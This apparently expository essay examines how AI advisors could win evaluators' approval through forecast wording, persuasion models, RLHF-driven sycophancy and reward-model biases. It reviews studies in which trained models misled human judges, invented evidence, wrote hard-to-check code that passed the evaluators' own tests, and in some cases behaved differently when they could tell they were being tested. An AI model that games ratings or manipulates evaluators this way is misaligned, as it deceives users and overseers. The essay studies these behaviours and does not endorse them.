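For forecasts, the theory covers an advisor that always restates its record in congruent form, because the advisor can adopt that rule in advance whether or not it is reliable. The theory fits less well when the advisor words each forecast before the match. It requires the frame to be independent of the evidence, but whether "A wins" turns out to be congruent depends on the result, which is also evidence about the advisor.

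If a frame only sets the prior, it must also shift the odds by the same factor whatever the evidence. Yeung's later experiment gives some reason to doubt that the shift is constant, because people seemed to mishandle the percentage mainly in incongruent forecasts. Wording may therefore affect how people read the evidence as well as their prior.

### Frames that merge different possibilities

A frame can also determine which possibilities a person tells apart. *Information Design with Frame Choice* (Evsyukova, Innocenti and Lomys, 2024) gives the example of a household choosing between a fixed-rate and a floating-rate loan. Interest rates have a 30% chance of staying low, a 65% chance of rising mildly and a 5% chance of rising sharply. Compared with the fixed loan, the floating loan gains the household 1 point if rates stay low, but loses it 1 point if they rise mildly and 10 if they rise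 sharply. The bank's advisor always wants the household to take the floating loan.

If the household understands all three possibilities, the advisor does best by recommending the floating loan whenever rates will stay low, in 6 of 13 cases when they will rise mildly, and never when they will rise sharply. The household then takes the floating loan 60% of the time.

Now suppose the household thinks only of "low" and "high" rates, and takes "high" to mean a mild rise. It puts the chance of high rates at 65% and expects to lose 1 point if they occur. The advisor can recommend the floating loan before every sharp rise, because the household doesn't consider sharp rises separately and so doesn't notice how the advisor treats them. The advisor can also recommend the loan before 7 out of 13 mild rises. The household takes the floating loan 70% of the time and believes that it breaks even. With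 the correct probabilities and payoffs, it loses 0.55 points on average.

Explaining the missing distinction would help this household, but it could do harm if the household had a different idea of "high". If that idea is three parts mild rise and one part sharp rise, the household puts the chance of high rates at 50% and expects to lose 3.25 points if they occur. This makes it cautious, so the advisor can persuade it to take the loan only 17 times in 30 (about 57%). A fully informed household takes the loan 60% of the time, so the advisor would choose to explain the difference. The explanation leaves the household slightly worse off, because its exaggerated fear had been protecting it from some bad recommendations.

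Evsyukova and colleagues also count an explanation as harmful if it leaves a household worse off by the household's own earlier estimates. If "high" means only a sharp rise, the household puts the chance of high rates at 5%. It takes the floating loan without persuasion and expects to gain 0.45 points. The explanation reduces that expected gain to zero. But such a household actually loses 0.85 points on average from the loan, and the explanation raises that true average to zero as well. Someone judging a disclosure rule should give more weight to the actual losses than to the household's estimates.

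These results depend on an assumption about how people revise their beliefs. When a possibility is split into parts, people tend to give the parts a higher total probability than they gave the whole. Evsyukova and colleagues cite several experiments as evidence of this tendency, but they assume a special form of it to keep the mathematics manageable.

The model captures a real danger in judging an AI advisor by its record. An evaluator may think of unreliability as making ordinary mistakes and overlook the chance that an advisor does well on routine questions but fails in rare emergencies. Every advisor with that weakness can then pass a test without the evaluator noticing anything odd. But the model doesn't explain Yeung's results, because someone who knows that either A or B must win can distinguish the same two outcomes whether they hear "70% chance A wins" or "30% chance A loses", so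 their frame, in the model's sense, is the same.

### Interpretations offered after the results

Sometimes a persuader cannot change the evidence or the possibilities, but can offer an interpretation of what has already happened. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) assumes that people adopt a proposed interpretation if it makes the known data at least as likely as their own interpretation does. They then use the adopted interpretation to update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

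In one example, an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. An investor who thinks one unknown success rate applies to all five, and who initially considers every rate equally likely, should give the sixth company a 57% chance of success. The entrepreneur says something changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count. The investor's estimate rises to 80%. The investor accepts this story because it raises the probability of the exact sequence of results from 1.7% to 8.3%, and would accept it even if one success rate did apply to all five companies.

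An AI advisor with two bad months followed by three good ones could make the same argument by pointing to a software update. The argument might be correct, since updates do change AI systems. But the evaluator's test can't distinguish a real improvement from a lucky run that the advisor noticed afterwards, because it doesn't account for the advisor choosing its explanation after seeing the results.

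A good story also cannot be too dramatic. Suppose an investor thinks 20% of funds are good and that high returns occur in 75% of good funds and 25% of bad ones. The investor then expects high returns 35% of the time, and seeing them raises the investor's belief that a fund is good to 43%. A broker who insists that only good funds have high returns will fail, because high returns would then occur at most 20% of the time, below the 35% the investor expects. The broker does best by claiming that good funds always have high returns and bad ones have them 18.75% of the time. This matches the 35% and raises the belief to 57%.

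In general, if the investor's own interpretation gives the data a probability F, no interpretation that the investor would accept can raise the belief in any state above

prior / F

For the evaluator who starts at 50% and approves at 60%, the advisor can find an interpretation that wins approval unless the record has a probability above 0.5 / 0.6, or 83%, under the evaluator's own account. Hardly any forecasting record is that predictable. Even the most likely sequence of results in ten independent matches with 70% favorites has a probability below 3%. The limit therefore barely protects an evaluator who is open to any interpretation.

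Real evaluators are more selective, but a long record may not protect them either. In an online appendix, Schwartzstein and Sunderam simulated persuaders who could claim only that the most recent part of a series of coin tosses was relevant, and whose claims had to fit the data at least as well as the truth. Longer series helped the persuader because they contained more favorable stretches to pick from.

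The business book *Good to Great* told such a story about real track records. Jim Collins studied 11 companies that had greatly outperformed the stock market for 15 years after a supposed leap to greatness. Schwartzstein and Sunderam calculate that the data available at the time were eight times as likely under a change in average returns at the leap as under constant average returns. Over nearly 20 further years, the companies did slightly worse than the market. With those years included, a leap fits the data 25% less well than constant average returns.

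Competition between persuaders doesn't necessarily help the evaluator. If an evaluator is open to every interpretation and two persuaders want opposite decisions, Schwartzstein and Sunderam predict that the evaluator will make the same decision as without the evidence. A rival can always propose that the record was bound to happen, so it proves nothing, and no other interpretation fits the record better. In the reliability example, the evaluator's prior of 50% is below the cutoff, so a rival could get even an advisor with an excellent record rejected.

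These limits all assume that the persuader cannot change the prior. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove in the appendix that a persuader who could propose both a prior and an interpretation could produce any belief in a fully open-minded receiver, by asserting that belief as the right starting point and claiming that the data would have appeared whatever the truth was. Dütting and colleagues let the frame set the prior, so in their theory the limit has to come from which beliefs language can actually produce, and finding that out requires experiments.

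Interpretation explains some of what an advisor can do with a finished record, such as choosing which period counts or claiming that a forecaster should get credit for naming the event that happened. It doesn't by itself explain why one sentence would work better than another with the same content. If an evaluator applies the same interpretation to "30% chance A loses" and "70% chance A wins", the two forecasts are the same data and lead to the same belief. The model could produce Yeung's effect only if the wording led people to adopt different interpretations, which Yeung's experiments did not test.

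Advisors can also prepare an interpretation in advance. Aina's *Tailored Stories* studies a persuader who has to offer one or more interpretations without knowing what the receiver will observe. An advisor does this when it says before a match that a win for the favorite would show the advisor's skill and an upset would be bad luck. Jain splits the roles between a well-meaning sender, who chooses how to generate the data, and a biased narrator, who explains the data afterwards. This resembles an independent auditor testing an AI advisor and publishing the results, while the advisor answers users' questions about them.

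## How training and feedback teach an AI which wording pays

In the persuasion models, a sender works out which message will benefit it. Training can lead an AI advisor to the same message without anyone working it out, because training makes the wordings that raters prefer more common.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) calculates how much more common sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief, becomes after training on human feedback. Its theorems apply to any measurable trait of an answer, including its wording.

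### How reward changes behavior

A model trained for reward alone could drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then maximizes

average reward − (1/β) × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure that earlier gave the distance between a forecast and a listener's prior. The number β is the optimization pressure. A larger β weakens the penalty, so the model can move further toward high-scoring answers. If training reaches the exact optimum, the probability of each answer becomes

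new probability = starting probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. At β = 1, an answer that scores one point above another gains on it by a factor of about 2.7. At β = 5, the factor is about 148.

The main theorem of Shapira and colleagues turns this formula into a statement about traits:

change in the trait's average = covariance of the trait with e^(β × reward) / Z

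The covariance is taken over the starting model's answers. A trait therefore grows exactly when the starting model's answers that have more of it also tend to carry a larger weight e^(β × reward). For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, with a starting share p, the formula becomes

change in share = p × (1 − p) × (average weight with the trait − average weight without it) / Z

The factor p × (1 − p) is largest when the starting share is 50% and zero when it is 0% or 100%, so this kind of training cannot spread a wording that the starting model never uses.

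When β is small, the weight is close to 1 + β × reward, and the change in share is roughly β × p × (1 − p) × the gap in average reward, so a trait becomes more common if answers with it score higher on average. When β is large, the highest-scoring answers dominate, and average reward may not predict which traits become more common.

Developers can also use a reward model without further training. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N answers to the same prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score. The change is then

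N × covariance of the trait with U^(N − 1)

where U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the given one. Only the ranking of the answers matters here. A tiny advantage in score can decide every choice if nothing else separates the answers.

### How biased choices become a reward gap

Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers. To measure the raters' bias, Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, in which one answer has the trait and the other lacks it. They average the log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), across these pairs, where P is the probability that a rater prefers the answer with the trait. If the raters' choices fit the form the reward model assumes and the data are unlimited, this average equals the gap in average reward between answers with the trait and answers without it.

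An answer type can win most of its comparisons and still have the lower average reward. Suppose that 80% of the answers naming the favorite beat the alternative 65% of the time, while the other 20% also contain a glaring mistake and win only 5% of the time. Answers naming the favorite then win 53% of comparisons. But their average log-odds are 0.8 × 0.62 − 0.2 × 2.94, or −0.09, so very weak training would make them slightly rarer. At β = 1, training would instead raise their share from 50% to 60%, because the answers with mistakes would have almost no weight. Shapira and colleagues also construct the opposite case, in which a trait becomes more common under weak pressure and less common under strong pressure. An auditor who compares only average scores could therefore be wrong about whether training will make a trait more or less common.

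Raters' choices may also not fit the assumed form. In one example with four possible answers, the raters' average log-odds favor the trait by 0.32, yet the best-fitting reward model scores answers with the trait 0.07 lower on average. A further theorem guarantees a reward gap in the same direction as the raters' bias if every relevant probability lies between 30% and 70%, the average log-odds bias is 0.26, and the reward model's predictions on mixed pairs are off by less than about five percentage points on average.

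Hiring more raters would not remove a bias that most of them share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this argument about working conditions that affect many raters in the same way. It argues that the resulting errors can survive the fitting of the reward model and grow under optimization. Most people also share a preference for forecasts that name the actual outcome, so more ratings from the same population would only measure that preference more precisely.

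Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that sycophancy will be worse if the person who wrote a question also rates the answers, because a rater who shares the user's misconception will tend to prefer answers that repeat it. This effect would matter most for forecasts whose outcome nobody observes.

### An illustration with two wordings

The figures below are an illustration that combines the forecasting experiments with the work on sycophancy. Neither set of studies trained an AI on two wordings of the same forecast.

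In the experiment with two investment analysts, 65.9% of people chose the one whose forecast had named the actual outcome. Suppose raters have the same preference between two wordings with identical content, and the likelier outcome occurs 70% of the time. The wording that names the likelier outcome then wins

0.7 × 65.9% + 0.3 × 34.1% = 56.4%

of comparisons. The reward gap is ln(0.564 / 0.436), or 0.26.

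If the advisor starts by using each wording half the time, then at β = 1 it would name the likelier outcome in 56.4% of its forecasts, the same rate at which raters prefer that wording. At higher values of β, training exaggerates the raters' preference, and the share rises to 78% at β = 5 and 93% at β = 10. The table shows how the gap depends on the strength of the favorite, assuming that raters prefer the congruent wording equally often at every probability.

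| Chance of the likelier outcome | Comparisons won by naming it | Reward gap | Share at β = 5 | Share at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 53.2% | 0.13 | 65% | 78% |
| 70% | 56.4% | 0.26 | 78% | 93% |
| 90% | 62.7% | 0.52 | 93% | 99% |

The result of training also depends on how often the advisor named the favorite beforehand. At β = 5, an advisor that already names a 70% favorite nine times in ten would rise only to 97%, and one that does so 1% of the time would reach just 3.5%. A model that has learned from ordinary human text probably starts out naming the favorite well over half the time, since people tend to do so.

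Giving the reward model the match result makes little difference if the advisor must choose its words before the match. With the result, the reward model can learn a gap of 0.66 in favor of whichever wording turned out to be congruent, but the advisor's expected advantage from naming the favorite is 0.7 × 0.66 − 0.3 × 0.66, which is again 0.26. If an advisor worded its track record after the results were in, the full gap of 0.66 would apply, and at β = 5 it would use the congruent wording 96% of the time.

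If wording alone decided the reward, an advisor using best-of-4 selection would name the likelier outcome 94% of the time, because the other wording could be chosen only if all four drafts used it. Real answers also differ in clarity, detail and other qualities. If those differences are unrelated to the wording and make scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, best-of-4 would choose the favored wording only about 57% of the time, and best-of-64 about 65%. In the training formula, the other qualities cancel out as long as they are unrelated to the wording and their rewards simply add to its reward, so the shares in the table stay the same.

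All these figures depend on the 65.9%, which comes from 85 people reading one invented story and averages over reading order, which had a large effect. The congruent forecast was also slightly less accurate, so the preference might be stronger between forecasts with equal content. In practice, training only approximates the optimum, and reward models learn from limited data.

### What reward models respond to

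A reward model can pass on the raters' preference only if its scores respond to wording, and there is good evidence that they do. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers from a standard test of reward models and altered them in ways that should not change which answer was better, such as paraphrasing the text or adding spaces around the punctuation. Ten leading reward models of the time picked the better answer less often on the altered pairs, and under some of the changes they did worse than chance.

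The mathematics questions show how a model can judge answers by a surface feature instead of their quality. In the original test, every correct answer had its result in a box, and every incorrect one had it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%.

Paraphrasing reduced accuracy less. In a reward model that the researchers trained in the standard way, accuracy fell by between 5 and 12 percentage points, depending on the type of task. A second model, trained to give paraphrases similar scores, lost less accuracy on ordinary conversation and safety questions but about as much on difficult conversation and reasoning. None of the alterations reworded a forecast of one outcome as the equivalent forecast of the other, so the size of that rewording's effect remains unknown.

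A reward model can learn to score a trait higher even if raters don't care about it. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes preference data in which answers containing certain keywords also tended to be better answers. On 1,000 new prompts, the reward model scored the answer with the keywords higher in 76.9% of pairs, with an average score of 5.84 against 5.23 for the answer without them. The researchers traced this to the link between keywords and quality in the data, and found that optimization then made the trait more common. Similarly, if an advisor's more careful drafts happened to say "A wins", training could make that phrase more common even if raters were indifferent to wording. A learned wording habit is therefore weak evidence that the raters were biased.

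Shapira and colleagues tested whether a measured reward gap predicts behavior. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken guess or a challenge such as "Are you sure?". For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models then scored the answers. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average. This proportion was similar for all three reward models, although the largest model was more than ten times the size of the smallest.

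The researchers then split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N selection to answers from a different language model. A larger N produced more sycophantic answers where the gap favored agreement and fewer where it favored correction. This second model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before.

The best-of-N result confirms that scores on one model's answers carry over to another's, but it is otherwise not very surprising, because the same reward model measured the gap and made the selection. The comparison before and after reinforcement learning addresses the main concern more directly, but it involves only one pair of models. It is also somewhat unclear what the gap measured. Shapira and colleagues point out that the instruction to support the user may have produced a warmer or more confident style, and the reward models may have been scoring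 that. They also derive a correction to the reward, discussed in a later section, that stops sycophancy from growing. Separate experiments test whether RLHF makes models better at misleading people.

### Learning one person's bias from their decisions

Training on pooled ratings teaches an advisor what works on raters in general. An advisor that deals with the same person many times could also learn about that person, even if it sees only their decisions. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, by Pan, Tambe, Zhao and Chen, shows how quickly this can happen.

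The receiver under-reacts to evidence, moving only a fraction α of the way from the prior to the correct posterior. The sender knows the prior and what both sides stand to gain, but not α. In each round, it chooses a signaling scheme and sees what the receiver does. The sender aims to keep its regret low, which is its total shortfall compared with a sender who knew α from the start.

The earlier evaluator starts with a 25% belief that the advisor is skilled, relies on it once that belief reaches 60%, and has α = 0.7. The advisor's best test raises the correct posterior to 75% and succeeds one time in three. If the advisor guesses that α is 0.65, it will choose a slightly harder test than necessary and succeed 31.7% of the time, a loss of less than two percentage points. If it guesses 0.75, it will choose a slightly easier test, and its success rate will fall from 33% to zero because even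 a pass will leave the evaluator just short of 60%.

Binary search does not account for this difference. It tries the midpoint of the range of possible values, keeps the half that fits the evaluator's response, and repeats. Estimating α to within one part in a million takes about 20 halvings, and any of them may use a test that is too easy. The advisor loses up to one success on average with each such test, because it learns nothing until the evaluator sees a pass. Over T rounds, regret grows in proportion to log T.

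The method in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* starts with a test that is certain to be hard enough and makes it easier in steps. When the evaluator first rejects an advisor who passed, α must lie between the last two values tried. The advisor then searches that range with a step equal to the square of the previous one. The steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and so on, so six phases are enough for a million rounds, and each phase has at most one test that is too easy. Regret over T rounds grows only as log log T, and the paper proves that no method can improve on that rate.

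A shop guessing what a customer will pay faces the same problem, because pricing slightly too high loses the sale, while pricing slightly too low loses only a little money. The result also extends to problems with many states and actions, using a first stage that quickly narrows the range before the cautious steps begin.

According to the paper, an evaluator can also end up either better or worse off when the advisor knows the evaluator's bias. Suppose an evaluator puts the chance that an advisor is skilled at 10%. The evaluator ignores the advisor when that chance is below 20%, relies on it a little between 20% and 50%, and relies on it fully above 50%. Relying a little gains the evaluator 4 points if the advisor is skilled and loses 1 point if it is weak. The advisor gains 2 points from a little reliance and 10 from full reliance.

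An advisor that wrongly assumes the evaluator follows Bayes' rule will aim for full reliance, using a test that raises the correct posterior to 50% one time in five. If α is 0.2, a pass raises the evaluator's belief only to 18%, so the evaluator ignores the advisor and gains nothing. An advisor that knows α would see that it can't get full reliance. To get a little reliance, it needs a test that raises the correct posterior to 60%. That better information gains the evaluator a third of a point on average.

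If α is one third, the mistaken advisor's test raises the evaluator's belief to 23%. This is enough for a little reliance, and the evaluator gains 0.30 points. Because the advisor doesn't know about the bias, it gives better evidence than it needs to. An advisor that knew α would use an easier test, with a correct posterior of 40%, and the evaluator's gain would fall to 0.25.

The bias in this work is under-reaction to evidence, not sensitivity to wording. Like any fixed distortion, it leads to the same belief whichever equivalent wording is used, so even an advisor that learned α perfectly would have no reason to prefer one. The speed of learning doesn't carry over to wording either, because it depends on a receiver with a sharp cutoff and a rule that never changes, whereas wording has only a small effect on one person's very noisy ratings. If one wording had a true win rate of 56.4%, an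 advisor would need about 250 comparisons from the same person before the observed rate would be expected to be two standard errors above 50%. Few users will ever rate that many forecasts, but a company that pools its users' ratings could collect them in an afternoon.

### Habit or strategy

The training formula doesn't refer to what the advisor knows or wants. Framing is selected if it spreads only because it scored well, and intended if the advisor uses a wording because of the rating it expects to get. Both kinds would look the same in a list of the advisor's forecasts.

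*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to tell such cases apart by behavior. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would be just as happy with a different action if that action were guaranteed to bring about the outcome. Someone who burns down a garage for the insurance money intends to get the money, because they would have no reason to start the fire if the payment were guaranteed. If the fire also destroys a neighbor's car, that is a side effect, because guaranteeing the car's destruction would not change the plan.

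The researchers tried this on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model said to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. By the definition, this is evidence that the model intended to get the user to seek help.

For an advisor, the outcome to guarantee is a good rating. A tester could tell it that a program will compute a Brier score, which is the same for both wordings, and see whether it still names the favorite. This simple version is weak because an advisor loses nothing by naming the favorite, whereas the owner who burns down a garage loses the building and so has a reason to stop. An advisor that had chosen the wording for the sake of ratings could keep using it out of indifference.

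The test is stronger if the advisor has a reason to use the other wording. For example, it might be instructed to state the chance of losing. If it does so when a program scores the forecast but writes "70% chance A wins" when a person will rate it, its wording depends on who is rating. A tester could also tell the advisor that a particular evaluator gives higher marks to forecasts that name the underdog. An advisor that was aiming at ratings should then switch, while one with a fixed habit would keep naming the favorite.

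A change in wording would still need careful interpretation, as another GPT-4 example shows. The model translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the definition implies that the model had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues describe two readings. The model may have recognized what the text was only after the user added that sentence, in which case it had not intended to teach the user. Or it may have known all along, and the added sentence shifted the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, in which case it may have intended to teach the user. Telling an advisor about its rater could likewise change its wording for some other reason, such as a shift to a more formal tone throughout the answer.

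Control conditions help test why an advisor favours a particular wording. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers reported that chimpanzees were composing sentences, until the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange with a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. Nim seemed to have learned that making many signs for an object he wanted would eventually bring it. Summerfield and colleagues recommend stating the mundane explanation in advance and designing the experiment so that the results could support it. For an advisor, the mundane explanation is that a wording became common because it scored well. A suitable control would give the advisor an equally long description of its rater that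 had no bearing on wording.

An advisor that can pick the higher-rated wording when a tester asks it to has shown capability, but evidence of strategy requires that it do so unasked. Mentioning the rater's preferences in its written reasoning would suggest strategy, but the lack of such a mention would prove little. In research that Summerfield and colleagues review, models that had changed their answer because of a hint mentioned the hint only 20–30% of the time. Some models can also distinguish tests from real use, and might behave differently in each.

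How developers train an advisor could affect which kind of framing it learns. Ward and colleagues discuss an AI that learned a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the AI ignored it and ran to the right. Another version, trained with the coin in many different places, went for the coin. By analogy, an advisor trained with only one kind of rater may learn only to prefer "A wins". An advisor trained with many kinds of rater, whose preferences it could infer from the conversation, would have more to gain from working out what each one rewards.

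Training records offer another check. If selection alone is at work, the log-odds of a wording should rise by about the reward gap for each unit of β, or 0.26 in the illustration. Growth at that rate needs no further explanation. Selection would less easily explain an advisor that read a description of a new evaluator's unusual tastes and adjusted its wording correctly, when nothing in its training had rewarded that adjustment.

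## What experiments on AI systems show

No published experiment appears to have shown that ratings can teach an AI advisor to gain from wording. Such an experiment would have to reward the advisor with human ratings while holding its content fixed, and find that approval rose but accuracy did not. The closest studies either train a model but let its content change, or test wording without any training.

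### Higher approval without better answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared language models before and after RLHF on two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of such arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. In the programming task, the researchers rewarded the model if its program passed the problem's two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

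The researchers then paid 35 people to judge the reading answers. These judges could see the passage and had three minutes per answer. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes per program. In all three versions of the experiment, RLHF barely changed how often the models were right.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
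|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The paper's abstract gives the increases in the first and last rows as 24.1% and 18.3%, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, evaluators approved wrong reading answers about 59% more often in the first row.

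RLHF changed the content of the answers a great deal. The reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less often when defending a wrong answer. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read. In one example, its faulty program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for being correct, the models improved and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards were the cause, not reinforcement learning in general.

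The rewards may have been more flawed than the paper acknowledged. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) report what they consider major bugs in the code. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the software cut them to 482 tokens during training, so the reading model usually had to guess. The reward models were never given the passage and could score arguments only on how convincing they sounded. Even before RLHF, the model the original team released chose answer "B" 88.5% of the time.

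Chandna and colleagues then reran the reading experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward. They supplied the full passages, switched to a newer language model that could handle them, and had it reason step by step. This time reward and accuracy rose together. The team did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two versions. In the programming task, the software had cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but the critics said they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the result there.

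The original team replied that popular training software often shortens texts, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitated people who have no time to check a long article. The team also called the work a "model organism", an artificial case built for studying a problem. The paper had presented the setup as standard practice, so the team was conceding part of the criticism.

The rerun also leaves the cause of the original result unclear. When the critics removed the passages again but kept the newer model and the step-by-step reasoning, accuracy dropped sharply, but training still did not raise reward while lowering accuracy. Missing text therefore can't be the whole explanation. The human data still show that people approved more wrong answers from these particular models, but they are weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect.

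Supplying missing information seems to have helped evaluators in the reading task, but it would not by itself stop them from rewarding a choice of words when they judge resolved forecasts. An evaluator who sees the stated probability and the result can already compute a Brier score, yet Yeung's participants still rated equivalent forecasts differently.

### Selecting replies that change people's minds

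*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports much larger human experiments. The researchers recruited 76,977 UK adults and instructed 19 language models to argue for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with each position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. The researchers also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims, using a language model with web search whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

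One of their methods is a form of best-of-N selection. They trained a reward model to predict how far each reply would shift a person's opinion, generated at least 12 possible replies at every turn, and sent the one with the highest score. With open models, this added 2.32 points to an average persuasive effect of 7.3 points but lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Training the same models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations raised accuracy by 4.89 points, with no detectable gain in persuasion.

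Differences between commercial models were larger. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI has not disclosed everything it changed, so outsiders cannot tell which change was responsible.

The inaccuracy seems to have been a byproduct of making more claims. The most persuasive instruction told models to supply facts and evidence, and the models that made the most claims tended to be less accurate. Under this instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. Pressure to persuade can therefore make an advisor less accurate even if false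 claims don't make it more persuasive.

Selection added only about 0.6 points for the commercial models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models gave more uniform replies, which left the reward model less to choose from. This fits the previous section's theory that selection can only amplify differences already present in a model's answers.

The study gives direct evidence that selecting an AI's replies by predicted human reactions changes what the AI tells people and shifts their opinions. It does not isolate the effect of wording, because the selected replies contained more claims. It also measured agreement with a political position, and people can come to agree with an advisor without rating its forecasts as more accurate.

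### Persuaders trained on simulated listeners

Other researchers have used reinforcement learning to train models to persuade, usually with another AI in place of the person. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) used language models as the sender and receiver in Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory. The sender argues for a claim, and the receiver picks one of seven stances. The sender's reward is its payoff from that stance minus the payoff it would have received if the receiver had acted on the prior. Training changes only the sender.

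A Llama model with three billion parameters became about as persuasive as much larger ones, and its gains carried over to other receivers. Cheng and You recruited 45 people to review 149 conversations, and the reviewers' judgments indicated that the simulated receiver's opinions changed in sensible directions and by sensible amounts. Nobody tried to persuade the reviewers themselves, so the study doesn't measure human approval. The sender could also change its content, and disputed opinions seldom have a result that can be used to score accuracy.

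The setup differs from the theory in that the trained sender has access to the state when it writes, instead of committing to a signaling scheme beforehand.

*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) extends this training to longer conversations. It measures the simulated listener's belief during the conversation and uses the changes as a reward, instead of waiting for the final decision. The trained models learned to first diagnose the listener's position and then act on it. A similar approach would help an advisor find the wording a particular evaluator favors, though the listeners here were again AI models.

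*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) attributes bad behavior in persuasion training to rewarding models for changing beliefs without specifying how they should do so. Rewarding perceived accuracy has the same flaw, because an advisor can earn the same reward with better forecasts or with wording that evaluators like more.

### Biases that remain in reward models

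Reward models are easier to test than people because a researcher can change one feature of an answer and have the model score it again. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models this way, including some of the best available, on questions with known answers.

In the test closest to framing, researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer without changing the answer. When only the correct answer carried this hedge, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five models preferred the confident one. Adding a hedge is not purely a change of frame, because it also gives the reader some information about the advisor's evidence. But the models favored confident answers whether or not they were correct, so an advisor trained on such scores would have a reason to drop its caveats.

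Some of the other biases differ between reward models. An older model favored long answers, while several newer ones penalized them, apparently because their developers had overcorrected. All five sometimes preferred an answer that repeated a user's mistake. On questions they could otherwise answer correctly, they did so between 24% and 63% of the time.

Fein and colleagues reduced the penalty for hedging by removing the direction in the model's internal activity that separates hedged answers from direct ones. This did not noticeably reduce accuracy on a general benchmark. The same method failed for agreement with users, because reducing agreement with their mistakes also caused other problems, such as less agreement when they were right. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) adds that correcting one bias can redirect optimization pressure to another. Correcting for length, for instance, is most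 likely to shift the pressure toward flattery and expressed confidence.

None of these tests asked a reward model to compare "70% chance A wins" with "30% chance A loses". The nearest evidence comes from AI systems that make decisions or give advice. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) tested whether an AI shopper built on GPT-4o responded differently to exactly equivalent facts in different wordings. Replacing "25%" with "1 in 4" had no effect on its choices. Telling it that nine in ten buyers keep a product, rather than that one in ten return it, affected its choices as much as a price difference of about 22%.

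*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) compared models' recommendations when a question described the same probabilities as gains or as losses. The recommendations differed between the two wordings in 34% of comparisons, while repeated answers to a single wording differed in only 7%. Replacing human evaluators with AI ones may therefore leave a framing bias in place, although neither study asked the AI to rate a forecast after the result was known.

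### When an AI rewords the same facts

*Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (De Lima, Liu and Yang, 2026) comes closest to showing that an AI's rewording shifts human judgments. A language model was told to rewrite factual claims in five styles, such as emotional language or an appeal to consensus, without changing the main assertion. A second model rejected versions that changed it. The researchers then showed 120 people a mix of original and reworded claims and collected 2,400 judgments of whether the claims were accurate.

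Acceptance of false claims varied with the style (p = 0.038), while acceptance of true claims did not vary reliably (p = 0.23). This is fairly weak evidence, since the researchers ran two tests and each person contributed 20 judgments. The rewording also added content. For example, the reworded version of "Stevie Ray Vaughan was born in Dallas, Texas" cited "a widely recognized authority". Support from a real authority would be a good reason to believe the claim, but this one did not exist. The study shows that wording affected people, but it did not test learning, because the model received no reward for being believed.

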